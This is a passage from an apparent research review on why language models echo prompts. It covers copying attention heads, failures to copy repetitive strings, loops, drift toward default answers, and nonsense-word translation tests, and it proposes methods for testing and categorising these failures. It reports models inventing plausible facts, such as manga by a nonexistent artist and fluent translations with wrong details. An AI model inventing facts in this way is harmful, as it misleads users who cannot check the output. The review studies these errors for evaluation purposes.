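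Copying may not have disappeared. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that large models' worst translation errors are mostly output in the wrong language, excess text and failed attempts to translate. An untranslated copy could count as the first or the last of these. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) checks for untranslated content separately from repetition and wrong-language output, which is a better way to study copying. On this evidence, researchers no longer describe copying as one of the main errors, but exactly how often large models copy remains unclear.

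### Separating habit and search from interpretation

A tester who finds that a model copies unfamiliar prompts should first rerun them with a different decoding method. If beam search returns a copy but most random samples carry out the task, the model was able to interpret the prompt, and the search method caused the copying. If unfamiliar prompts raise the copy rate under beam search but not under random sampling, the model is probably less certain about the answer on those prompts rather than more inclined to copy.

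Beam search is a less likely cause of copying in chat models, which seldom use wide beams. Greedy decoding can still favour copies, and small chat models did echo more often at temperature 0 in most comparisons, but greedy decoding produces a copy only if the copy's first token is the most probable one. For these models, it is worth checking whether they learned to copy during instruction tuning. Where the tuning data is public, a tester can search it for replies that repeat the request, remove them, and tune the base model again. If the copies largely disappear, the tuning data was the cause.

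Tracing the copying to training data or decoding does not prove that the model understood the prompt. M2M-100 may have tended to copy and also been unable to translate the Welsh. To find out whether it could, the tester needs to see what the model produces when it doesn't copy, for example by blocking the prompt's first token at the start of the reply. A correct answer would show that the model could do the task, but a wrong one might be the result of blocking that token.

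## Tracing copying inside the model

If a developer has published a model's parameters, also called its weights, researchers can switch off the attention heads that copy text and see what the model writes without them. Feucht and colleagues did this with four base models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

Feucht and colleagues proposed that language models have two routes for copying, one that works token by token and one that carries the meaning of a whole word. They based this on a theory from the psychology of reading that people can read a word either by converting its letters into sounds or by recognising the whole word and its meaning. Brain injuries can damage the first route and spare the second. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", keeping roughly the right meaning.

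### Finding the two kinds of head

To find the attention heads, the researchers saved a head's output while the model processed one prompt and inserted it while the model processed another. The bird name "waxwing", for example, splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing".

1. The first prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". The model can copy "ax" from earlier in the prompt.
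2. The second prompt is the same except that new random tokens replace everything in the first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.
3. The researchers take one head's output from the first prompt, at the token just before the final "w", and insert it at the same place in the second prompt.
4. They measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

At that point in the prompt, the next token is "w" and "ax" comes after it. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w". If a head raises the probability of "ax", it is probably carrying the whole word. A head's concept score is the average of

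*P*("ax", with the head's output inserted) − *P*("ax", without it)

over 1,024 names and similar phrases. The token score uses random tokens instead of a name and measures the effect on the next token.

A head might also score well by copying several tokens at a time, regardless of their meaning. Feucht and colleagues tested for this by measuring the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effect was at most a third as large as for names.

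The two rankings had little overlap, and the heads also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended mainly to the first token, "window", and the concept heads to the last, "ane".

### Switching each kind off

In the main test, each prompt gave a list of ten words, then a second list with the first nine answers filled in, and the model had to supply the tenth. In one French-to-English translation prompt, the tenth word was "saumons", so the answer was "salmon". Other tasks called for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or plain copies, and one used random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The researchers switched off a head by replacing its output with its average output on ordinary text.

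The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Task | Token heads off | Concept heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalise English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Either route can copy an English word, so the model could still do that task without the other. The separation was less clear for single-token words and in some of the other models. Switching off concept heads damaged nonsense copying in OLMo-2-7B, and switching off token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms in Pythia-6.9B. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Pythia's two routes may not have fully separated because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others trained on at least 2 trillion.

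They also gave Llama-2-7B a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* twice and let it continue. The intact model repeated the sentence word for word. After they switched off the top 32 token heads, about 3% of the model's 1,024 heads, it began to paraphrase. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and it dropped "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B, with the same number of heads off, rewrote a Python loop as more compact code that did the same thing.

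These are individual examples, and the study does not measure how often the models paraphrased. The paraphrases did not always preserve the meaning. In OLMo-2's version of the Nabokov sentence, the narrator rereads the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Without their token heads, OLMo-2 and Pythia copied none of the words when they had to continue a repeated list of English words, though they did much better on the scored test, which supplied the first nine.

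### Word meanings and tasks

The concept heads seem to carry meanings that are not specific to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads.

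A third group, called function vector heads, helps determine which task the model performs. Inserting their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model give the right word in English instead of Russian. This did not work for every pair of prompts, but it suggests a model can represent a word's meaning separately from what to do with the word.

Verbatim copying and the handling of meaning can fail separately. Llama-2-7B could still copy nonsense with its concept heads turned off, and could still translate with its token heads turned off. A verbatim copy therefore doesn't show whether the model represented the text's meaning. A model might also represent every word of an instruction without identifying the task.

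That last possibility is speculative, because these experiments used base models and lists of words, not chat models echoing instructions. The concept route itself has some later support. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that removing a small set of heads caused large drops in accuracy on a concept-copying test with pronouns.

### Requested copying of repetitive strings

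People who say a model "simply repeats" what it can't understand seem to assume that repeating is easy. In June 2026, Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* by asking five commercial models to copy strings exactly: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. They set Gemini's reasoning to low and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen.

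There were three main tasks:

- **Recursive strings.** The string starts as a single 0 or 1. In each round, the program writes the string, a random symbol, and the string again. Lengths ran from 128 to 4,095 symbols.
- **Unbalanced strings.** Each letter is "a" with 95% probability and "b" otherwise, over a similar range of lengths.
- **Sensor readings.** The model has to rewrite 200, 300, 400 or 500 numbers as a Python list. The numbers repeat in a cycle of two to ten values, as readings from a swinging pendulum might.

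Each task had 50 examples at each length or range of lengths. All five models became less accurate as the strings got longer, and accuracy often fell well below 50%.

One wrong or missing symbol made the whole answer count as wrong. A model that copied each symbol correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would copy 88% of 128-symbol strings perfectly, 37% of 1,000-symbol strings and 2% of 4,000-symbol strings. Many of the failures may therefore have been nearly perfect copies.

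Chance errors do not explain all the failures, though. In another test, Wen and colleagues kept the strings' length at 1,000 and varied the amount of repetition by repeating a block of 4 to 10 letters and then flipping some letters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all did worse when fewer letters were flipped, so the more regular strings were harder to copy.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found the same pattern in leading models, which copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones. When Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters with reasoning turned off, it sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped early and sometimes returned nothing. Across all lengths, it returned 112 empty replies: 69 for strings of identical characters, 43 for moderately repetitive strings and none for random ones. A long random string is almost certainly absent from the training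 data, so novelty alone does not make a string hard to copy.

### Where the match becomes ambiguous

Wen and colleagues describe two ways a model can copy a string. It can track its position, so that after writing three symbols it copies the fourth symbol of the source. Or it can match context, by searching the source for the last few symbols it wrote and copying what follows them. Induction heads do something close to context matching.

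The recursive procedure can turn 0 into 010 in one round and into 0100010 in the next. The table shows what happens if a model copying 0100010 matches only the last two or three symbols of its copy.

| Copied so far | Symbols matched | Where they occur in the source | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 00 | Positions 3–4, followed by 0; positions 4–5, followed by 1 | Write 0 |
| 010 | 010 | Positions 1–3, followed by 0; positions 5–7, followed by the end | Write 0 |
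| 0100010 | 010 | Positions 1–3, followed by 0; positions 5–7, followed by the end | Stop |

The model might write the wrong symbol in the first row, stop too early in the second, and carry on too long in the third. A longer match helps in the first and third rows. For example, the string's last four symbols, 0010, occur only once in the source. But each round of the recursive procedure roughly doubles the length of match required. In a full string of 4,095 symbols, the first 2,047 are identical to the last 2,047. If every symbol is the same, the model can never use matching to determine when to stop.

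A model that tracked its position would copy any of these strings easily. Tracking position is difficult because the distance from a copied symbol back to its source depends on the length of the string. If the source has 50 symbols, the model must look back 50 places plus a fixed number for the text in between, and each additional symbol adds one place. Most current models represent position with a method called RoPE, which is better suited to looking back a fixed distance.

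Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with a position method of this type cannot copy all binary strings of up to five symbols. Two layers can in principle copy all strings up to a length that depends on how large the weights can be. The practical limit therefore seems to come from what models learn rather than what a transformer can represent. In a small model they trained to copy, some attention followed markers around the string, as position tracking would require, and some followed matching context.

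They also trained models with a different method, 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, the columns line up whatever the length. After further training on unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens, the models with 1.4 billion parameters copied this percentage of new ones correctly:

| Position method | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
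|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

(The paper's two tables of scores for recursive strings disagree with each other, so the comparison here uses unbalanced strings only.)

This is good evidence that the position method matters in small models. The commercial models' weights are not public, so for them the explanation remains a conjecture that fits their errors. Mattar and Li (2026) found a related weakness in Claude Opus 4.6, which was wrong most of the time when asked for the second-to-last line of a two-line piece of code.

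### Copying as a skill

A model that can't do what a prompt asks may also be unable to copy the prompt exactly, so not every failing model will fall back on copying. A model could instead return a shortened version, a loop of repeated text or nothing at all, as Qwen3.5 did.

The commercial models were also given a clear instruction, to copy a string exactly, and failed to carry it out. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a practical version of the problem. A model writing a long list of constants into a program may omit or duplicate some, and the program may still run without an error. People would not normally conclude from these errors that the model had misunderstood the request.

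But these results are weak evidence of how often models echo ordinary prompts, which are typically much shorter than 4,000 symbols and much less repetitive. A model could easily fail these tests and still echo a 40-word instruction perfectly. The results do matter for anyone who tests echoing with long or repetitive text, because a model may copy the text with errors, and an exact-match check would miss it.

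### Using ablation and forced openings

Suppose an open-weight model sometimes repeats a request to translate a sentence into French instead of answering it. A tester can switch off the model's copying heads to see whether it could have translated the sentence. Translation suits this test better than Pig Latin, because a Pig Latin answer consists mostly of letters from the prompt, and switching off copying heads might damage the model's ability to write one.

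The tester first has to find the copying heads. A common method is to show the model a sequence of *N* tokens twice and calculate each head's induction score:

*I* = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1), for *i* from *N* + 1 to 2*N* − 1,

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. This is the average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of 1,000 common tokens. The score shows where a head attends but not how it affects the output, so it is worth checking the top heads with the insertion method that Feucht and colleagues used.

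Next, the tester switches off the highest-scoring heads in steps, perhaps 8, 16 and then 32, and compares the replies with those given when several random sets of the same size are switched off instead. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its random sets. The tester also runs ordinary requests that the model normally handles well, to see how much switching off the heads harms its general performance.

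If the echoes turn into correct translations, the model was able to interpret the request, and copying had kept it from translating. If they turn into nonsense, we learn very little, particularly if the model also gets worse at ordinary requests. The model may also start to paraphrase the English sentence, as Llama-2-7B did with Nabokov. It would then still be repeating its input, but a count of verbatim copies would miss this. Okulska and colleagues counted only verbatim copies, so some of the sharp fall in echoes they saw after ablation could be due to paraphrasing.

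To test starting a copy separately from continuing one, the tester could switch the heads off only for the first three tokens the model writes in one run, and only for the later tokens in another.

A tester can force the opening of the reply without ablating anything. If the sentence is "The children played near the river", the tester can start the reply with "Les" and see whether the model continues with "enfants ont joué près de la rivière". If it does, the model could translate the sentence once the reply had been started. However, "Les" is a strong hint to write French, so the tester should also try the same opening with the instruction removed and only the English sentence left in the prompt. If the model still translates, the hint was enough to produce a translation, and the first result does not show that the model had interpreted the instruction.

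Ablation is also limited because networks often have spare parts that do the same job. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five known induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's ability to predict repeated random text. Removing a larger group of connected heads eliminated nearly all of that ability, although the additional heads had almost no effect individually. If echoing continues after a tester switches off the top few heads, other heads may be keeping it going.

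Copying also depends on parts of the model other than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from several small models, and separately removed the same layer's MLP block, which processes each token on its own. Removing the block damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the loss was 2.16 for the block and 1.41 for the head. A large effect from removing a head therefore shows that copying depends on that head, but not that the head does the copying alone.

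The number of induction heads also does not measure how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied better.

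## Comparing copying with other failures on unfamiliar input

A copy rate alone does not show whether copying is a model's usual failure on unfamiliar prompts. If a model copies 3% of them, copying is its only failure if it answers the rest correctly, but a small share of its failures if it invents answers to most of the rest. A test of copying therefore also has to record what the model does when it doesn't copy.

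### Looping and inventing facts

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models produce when they don't know enough to answer, which they call fallback behaviours. A model may repeat what it has already written, write text that follows a rigid pattern with small changes, or invent plausible facts. They used four sets of questions:

- 95 trivia questions whose answers are short lists of well-known facts
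- 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia
- list questions of the same kind with made-up names in place of the real subjects
- requests for biographies of 125 people, 25 from each of five levels of fame

The list prompts asked for 25 items, often more than exist. One began with "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and then the number 1. The rings have only five colours, so a model that fills the list has to put something else in the other 20 places. Ivgi and colleagues labelled each item as correct, invented or repeated. They tested the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, mostly with greedy decoding.

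Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and more invented ones, and repeated themselves less. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion training tokens, and invented more answers as training continued. Instruction-tuned models also tended to repeat less and invent more than their base versions, although Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject.

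The prompts with made-up names are the clearest examples of questions that no model can answer. One asked for manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, who doesn't exist. Invented items made up about 15% of answers from Pythia models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. None of these models declined to answer.

Asking for 25 items encourages a model to keep going, so Ivgi and colleagues also asked the trivia questions without the number. Larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items (the average fell from 16.4 to 9.7) and invented more (the average rose from 2.9 to 6.2). Nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of and then stop.

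The same order appeared within single lists, where a model usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. (The formula printed for measuring this would give the reverse order a higher score, presumably because of a misprint.) Sampling at a higher temperature reduced Pythia-12B's repeats, which would look like an improvement if only repeats were counted, but it also increased inventions and lowered the number of correct answers.

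In all of these cases, the model repeated its own earlier output, so the repeats were loops, not prompt echoes. If a model had copied the opening line of the prompt and started a new list, Ivgi and colleagues would probably have recorded a change of topic, so their ordering doesn't include echoing. In the small chat models that Okulska and colleagues tested, size had no consistent effect on echoing, so echoes may not belong with loops as something weak models do. Ivgi and colleagues also tested only the recall of facts. They left open whether their ordering holds when a model has to work with information in the prompt, for example to transform a sentence.

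### Drifting towards a constant answer

Another possibility is that a network pays less attention to its input as the input becomes stranger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that its output then moves towards the best answer it could give without seeing the input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution:

*f*\* = argmin over *f* of (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ),

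where *y*₁, ..., *y*ₙ are the *N* correct answers in the training data and *L* is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The hypothesis is that as inputs become less probable under the training distribution, the network's output tends to approach *f*\*. If 70% of the reviews in a training set are positive, for example, the best constant answer under the usual loss for classifiers is a 70% probability of "positive". Under squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

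Kang and colleagues tested this on eight data sets. They measured unfamiliarity by training a small model to tell the test data from the training data. The better the small model did this, the closer the main network's outputs usually were to the constant.

They also offer an explanation. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants. Unfamiliar inputs match the weights less well, so the product shrinks from layer to layer, and the constants increasingly determine the output. In the networks they examined, the constants alone gave an output close to *f*\*. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool a network.

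Seven of the eight data sets contained images. The only text experiment used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews, so the results give no direct evidence about models that write text. For a next-token predictor, the best constant output would be the overall frequency of each token in the training text. Under greedy decoding, a model whose predictions had fully shifted to those frequencies would repeat the same very common token in a loop. Echoing the prompt is almost the opposite of giving a constant answer, because an echo changes whenever the prompt does.

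Chat models probably don't drift that far, because even a strange request contains many familiar tokens in a familiar chat format, and each token the model writes gives it more ordinary text to continue. If they did drift in this way, we would expect them to repeat strange prompts word for word less often.

A model could still have a stock reply for a type of request it handles badly. The early OpenAI model text-davinci-001 did something like this with Morse code. When a user asked it to encode "pasta" at temperature 0, it produced the Morse for "I CAUGHT THE FISH", and it gave the same phrase for "bowling ball", "teeming" and several other inputs. The older davinci-instruct-beta mostly looped, for example by writing an R and then endless L's for "pasta". For "in", it wrote one Morse letter and then alternated between a made-up request to translate "out" and the original request to translate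 "in", so this reply was partly an echo and partly a loop.

The newer text-davinci-002 encoded "hello world" correctly but turned "THE WEATHER IS CLOUDY" into "THE CAUGHT FISH". This progression from loops to a stock phrase, and then to a phrase partly adapted to the request, loosely resembles the ordering Ivgi and colleagues found. But it comes from a few prompts, and the origin of the stock phrase is unknown; it might have been a memorised example rather than anything like an optimal constant.

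A default answer can also be useful. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always guessing a label that is correct with probability *p* gives an average reward of 5*p* − 4, which is negative when *p* is below 0.8. Abstaining is therefore usually the best constant choice, and a network that moves towards it on unfamiliar inputs will become more cautious.

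### When a familiar task overrides the request

Other default answers do depend on the prompt, but they answer a more common request than the one the user made. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions that go against habits models acquire in instruction tuning, half in English and half in Chinese. The eight types include writing code without comments, giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks, and deliberately answering easy questions wrongly. In one question, two people run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the user asks how far each ran. The question looks as if it needs a calculation, but both ran 400 metres.

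The printed failures are mostly competent answers to the wrong request. Doubao-1.6-Thinking was told to get only one of five easy questions right, but it answered all five correctly. Another question asked for the weight of an empty cup and offered four wrong options. Claude Opus 4 calculated the correct weight, 75 grams, found that it wasn't among the options, and chose 45 grams anyway. It had evidently processed the question, so an inability to interpret the prompt would not easily explain this failure.

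The output closest to a copy came from gpt-oss-120b. The model was asked to misspell six adjectives in a passage and returned the passage with only one of them misspelt, but a correct answer would also have kept nearly all of the text the same.

Scores on the English questions ranged from 30.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to 75.7 for OpenAI's o3. Reasoning generally raised scores. For example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 54.2 and the non-reasoning version scored 40.3. But on questions with no correct option, the reasoning version scored 5.9 and the non-reasoning version scored 34.8.

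When Zhang, Lei and colleagues took the best of 32 replies to each question, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher. They conclude that the questions are within the models' abilities. That seems right for many of the questions, but taking the best of 32 is a lenient test, because a model that succeeds on a question one time in ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts.

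Models from late 2025 still made these errors. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives scores of 78.9 for GPT-5 and 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.3 for the newer GPT-5.2. GPT-5 averaged about 75 across the two languages in the original tests, so differences of a few points between reports mean little.

A wrong answer to an unusual instruction might also come from a model that can't do the underlying task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separated the two by giving Qwen3.5 models the same multiple-choice questions twice. One instruction asked for the correct option and the other for an incorrect one. Their failure rate is

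P(correct option when asked for an incorrect one | correct option when asked for the correct one).

On a reading test for middle-school pupils, the model with 0.8 billion parameters reverted to the usual answer 95.7% of the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 4.2% of the time. Choosing at random would give 25%, so the smallest model was still doing the usual task rather than guessing. But larger models did not always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion model reverted more often than the 9-billion one.

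For the multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina compared only the scores that the model gave to A, B, C and D as its next token. The model could not copy the prompt, refuse or ask what the user meant, so this set-up cannot show how common copying is; that requires a test in which the model writes freely.

### Nonsense with a familiar grammatical shape

A model can answer a nonsensical question as if it were a familiar one. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has roughly the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?" The paper argues that models learn to associate such sequences with particular subjects, and sometimes rely on that association instead of the meaning.

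In a controlled test, they trained OLMo-2 models further on pairs such as a city and its country, using one grammatical pattern for each subject area. They then changed the wording. The table shows the percentage of correct completions by the instruction-tuned models:

| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Same pattern, synonyms | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Same pattern, antonyms | 90 | 90 | 93 |
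| Same pattern, random words | 24 | 22 | 13 |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 53 | 75 | 84 |

Replacing words with their opposites hardly changed accuracy, but replacing them with random words lowered it a great deal, so the Paris question is not typical of the controlled results. Zewe writes in MIT News that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. That describes the antonym results much better than the random-word results.

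When the prompt used a pattern from another subject area, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%. Shaib and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relied on grammar. But they had deliberately made the sentences vague. In one training pattern, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something, which could be a country, a capital or a famous resident. The grammatical pattern was often the best clue to which answer was correct, so learning to rely on it made sense with this data.

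Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on prompts from a public instruction-tuning collection. On a sentiment-classification task, when random words filled a grammatical pattern that the model normally handled, Llama 4 Maverick was correct 83% of the time, GPT-4o 50% and OLMo-2-7B 15%. They could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on this collection, and they tested no reasoning models. They scored replies by looking for the correct label in the output, so a reply that only repeated a list of possible labels might have counted as correct, depending on how they cleaned the output first.

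Varying a prompt's wording could help explain a default answer. If a model says "France" whenever "Paris" appears, it is probably relying on the link between the two names. If it says "France" only when the grammar is familiar, the grammar is the more likely cause.

### When copying is a good forecast

In some tasks, copying works better than a more elaborate response. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, studied models that developers train on many kinds of time series so that they can forecast new ones. One of these, Chronos, often forecast chaotic systems by copying an earlier stretch of the data. Zhang and Gilpin wrote a short program that does nothing else:

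1. Take the last *D* values in the data.
2. Compare them with every earlier run of *D* values, leaving out the most recent ones, and find the closest match.
3. Copy everything that followed the match, up to the end of the data.
4. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied stretch.

Suppose the data are 3, 7, 9, 4, 1, 2, 5, 8, 3.1, 6.9 and *D* is 2. The closest match to the last two values is 3, 7, at the beginning. The program forecasts 9, 4, 1, 2, 5, 8, 3.1, 6.9, and then starts again from 9. An induction head works similarly, but the program matches several values at once and does not need them to be identical.

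Zhang and Gilpin tested the program on 135 simulated chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience and climate science. They ran it from 20 random starting points per system, each time using 512 values to predict the next 300. The program made smaller errors than six leading forecasting models, including Chronos, and better reproduced the systems' long-term behaviour. It used about a millionth of the computation Chronos did.

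Copying works here because a chaotic system still follows fixed rules, so similar states have similar futures for a while. Several successive measurements can usually substitute for the system's full state, which a single measurement does not give. If the recent values closely match an earlier stretch, the values that followed that stretch are a good prediction of what comes next.

The guide becomes less reliable with time. Small differences grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, a period that depends on the system and corresponded to 30 values in these tests. A difference of 0.001 would grow to about 0.15 after five such periods. More data helps because it makes a close match more likely. If *L* is the number of values in the context, the distance to the best match should shrink in proportion to

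*L*^(−1/*d*),

where *d* is the fractal dimension of the system, roughly a measure of how much space its possible states fill. When *d* is 2, four times as much data halves the distance. The rates that Zhang and Gilpin measured across the systems broadly agreed with this formula.

The program had no training, yet it could forecast systems it had never encountered. In this sense copying was a sound way to generalise. But copying depends on the system continuing to behave as it did before, so if a series is rising steadily, the copied values will be too low. Chronos did better than the program when the context was short, perhaps because it can also continue a recent trend.

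Some of the other models failed by flattening their forecasts towards the average. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training with squared error. The average is the constant prediction with the lowest squared error, so this failure resembles the drift that Kang and colleagues describe. However, it appeared as forecasts became longer, and unfamiliar data may not have been the cause.

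The program also did well on four other kinds of data, including heart recordings and electronic circuits. But Moirai and Time-MoE had slightly smaller average errors than it did on turbulence over the first 50 steps.

Zhang and Gilpin argue that a forecasting model that can't beat copying has probably not learned the underlying physics. The copying program has learned no physics, yet its forecasts are good. But its task was to continue the data, and it did this by copying what came after a relevant match. A chat model that repeats a request for a translation instead of translating does nothing comparable, so these results don't make prompt echoes any more useful.

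### Sorting the replies

A tester can compare copying with other failures by sorting every reply into one of seven groups. Suppose a user asks a model to write "pasta" in Morse code with the dots and dashes swapped.

| Group | Possible reply | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The request, word for word | It matches the prompt |
| Loop | `-.. -.. -.. -..` until the length limit | It matches the model's own earlier output |
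| Default answer | `.--. .- ... - .-` | It answers the ordinary request, or comes back for many different words |
| Invention | `-... . .- -.`, which is Morse for "bean" | It has specific content with no basis in the prompt or the facts |
| Refusal | A statement that the model can't do this | It declines and attempts no answer |
| Clarifying question | A question about which version of Morse to use | It asks for information relevant to the task |
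| Success | `-..- -. --- . -.` | It meets the request |

The standard for success depends on the prompt. If the user asks for manga by someone who doesn't exist, the best answer is to say there seems to be no such artist, but that would be scored as a refusal in most other tests. In a grid puzzle, a copy of the grid in the prompt may be partly correct.

A tester can rarely distinguish a default answer from an invention by looking at one reply. "I CAUGHT THE FISH" looks like an invention until the model gives it for several unrelated words. The tester should run the same instruction with different inputs and look for answers that stay the same. If a reply shows two failures, such as a copy followed by a loop, it is simplest to label it by the first and record the second separately.

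People or another language model can classify the replies that a text comparison does not identify as copies or loops. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used language models as judges and raised their accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing a suitable judge and instructions for each type of question. Even 98% accuracy could be too low for rare failures. If 1% of replies are copies and the judge wrongly labels 2% of the others as copies, about two-thirds of the replies it labels as copies will be mislabeled.

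The tester can then compare the groups for familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same prompts. It also helps to repeat the comparison using only the prompts whose familiar version the model handled correctly, as Farajidizaji and Raina did. This leaves out many failures that have nothing to do with the unfamiliar instruction. Here is a made-up result, in percentages of replies:

| Group | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
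|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 4 |
| Loop | 1 | 2 |
| Default answer | 10 | 40 |
| Invention | 5 | 20 |
| Refusal | 2 | 3 |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 1 |
| Success | 80 | 30 |

Copying is four times as common on the unfamiliar prompts, but it accounts for only 3 points of the 50-point fall in success, while default answers account for 30.

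## Testing whether models carry out unfamiliar instructions

A prompt can be strange because of the text it contains or because of what it asks for. "Translate this into ordinary English" is a familiar instruction, even if the text below it is full of invented words. A request for a story in which every verb has an unrelated verb beside it is an unfamiliar instruction, although it uses ordinary words. If models repeated any prompt unlike their training data, they should repeat both kinds. In the experiments below, the stronger models mostly tried to do what the prompt asked, and sometimes did it very well.

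### Nonsense words in English sentences

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave language models English passages in which nonsense strings replaced most or all of the content words, such as nouns and verbs. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", and grammatical words such as "the" and "to". They picked the strings at random, so the sound of a string gave no clue to the word it replaced.

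One of their sentences is "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Several cues remain:

| What remains | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "He" at the start | A male person or animal does something |
| "-ed" on the second word | "Dwushed" is a verb in the past tense |
| "a" | One countable thing follows |
| "ghanc" between "a" and "zawk" | "Ghanc" probably describes the thing |
| "zawk" at the end | "Zawk" is the thing the action affects |

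These cues rule out "He slept", but "He bought a used car" and "He peeled a ripe peach" both fit. The rest of the passage helps, although its content words are nonsense too. Just before this sentence, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down", and the man then puts his zawk "plonge to hers". Few phrases fit the first pattern as well as "pulled up an empty chair, and sat down". Given the whole passage, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

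A longer example was a legal passage that began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out that it was about federal law overriding state law in the United States, but its translation used cigarettes as the example, while the original used labels on medical devices.

The second example came from a sports article that ESPN had published the same day, so it can't have been in the training data. The text kept its original numbers, and Gemini correctly translated "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "had 88 receptions for 884 yards". But it named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth", almost the opposite. The translation reads smoothly throughout, so a reader without the original could not tell which parts were accurate.

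The third was a recent Reddit post by someone who had bought a Dutch bacon and wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about MSG, a flavour enhancer, in the United States. It kept the outline of the story, in which the writer tries the product at home, reads the label and finds conflicting advice. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored the word "Netherlands", the translation became a question about Dutch smoked beef, which is much closer to the original.

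Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also replaced every content word in the legal passage with "BLANK", leaving phrases such as "BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still produced a passage about federal and state law. It named Massachusetts, the state in the original, although none of the remaining words indicate a particular state. The passage comes from the supplementary materials of a published paper, so the model may have seen it in training. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that this was not simple recall, because no model ever recovered the original example of hearing aids. The model may also have drawn Massachusetts from general knowledge, since the Supreme Court struck down some of the state's rules on tobacco advertising in 2001.

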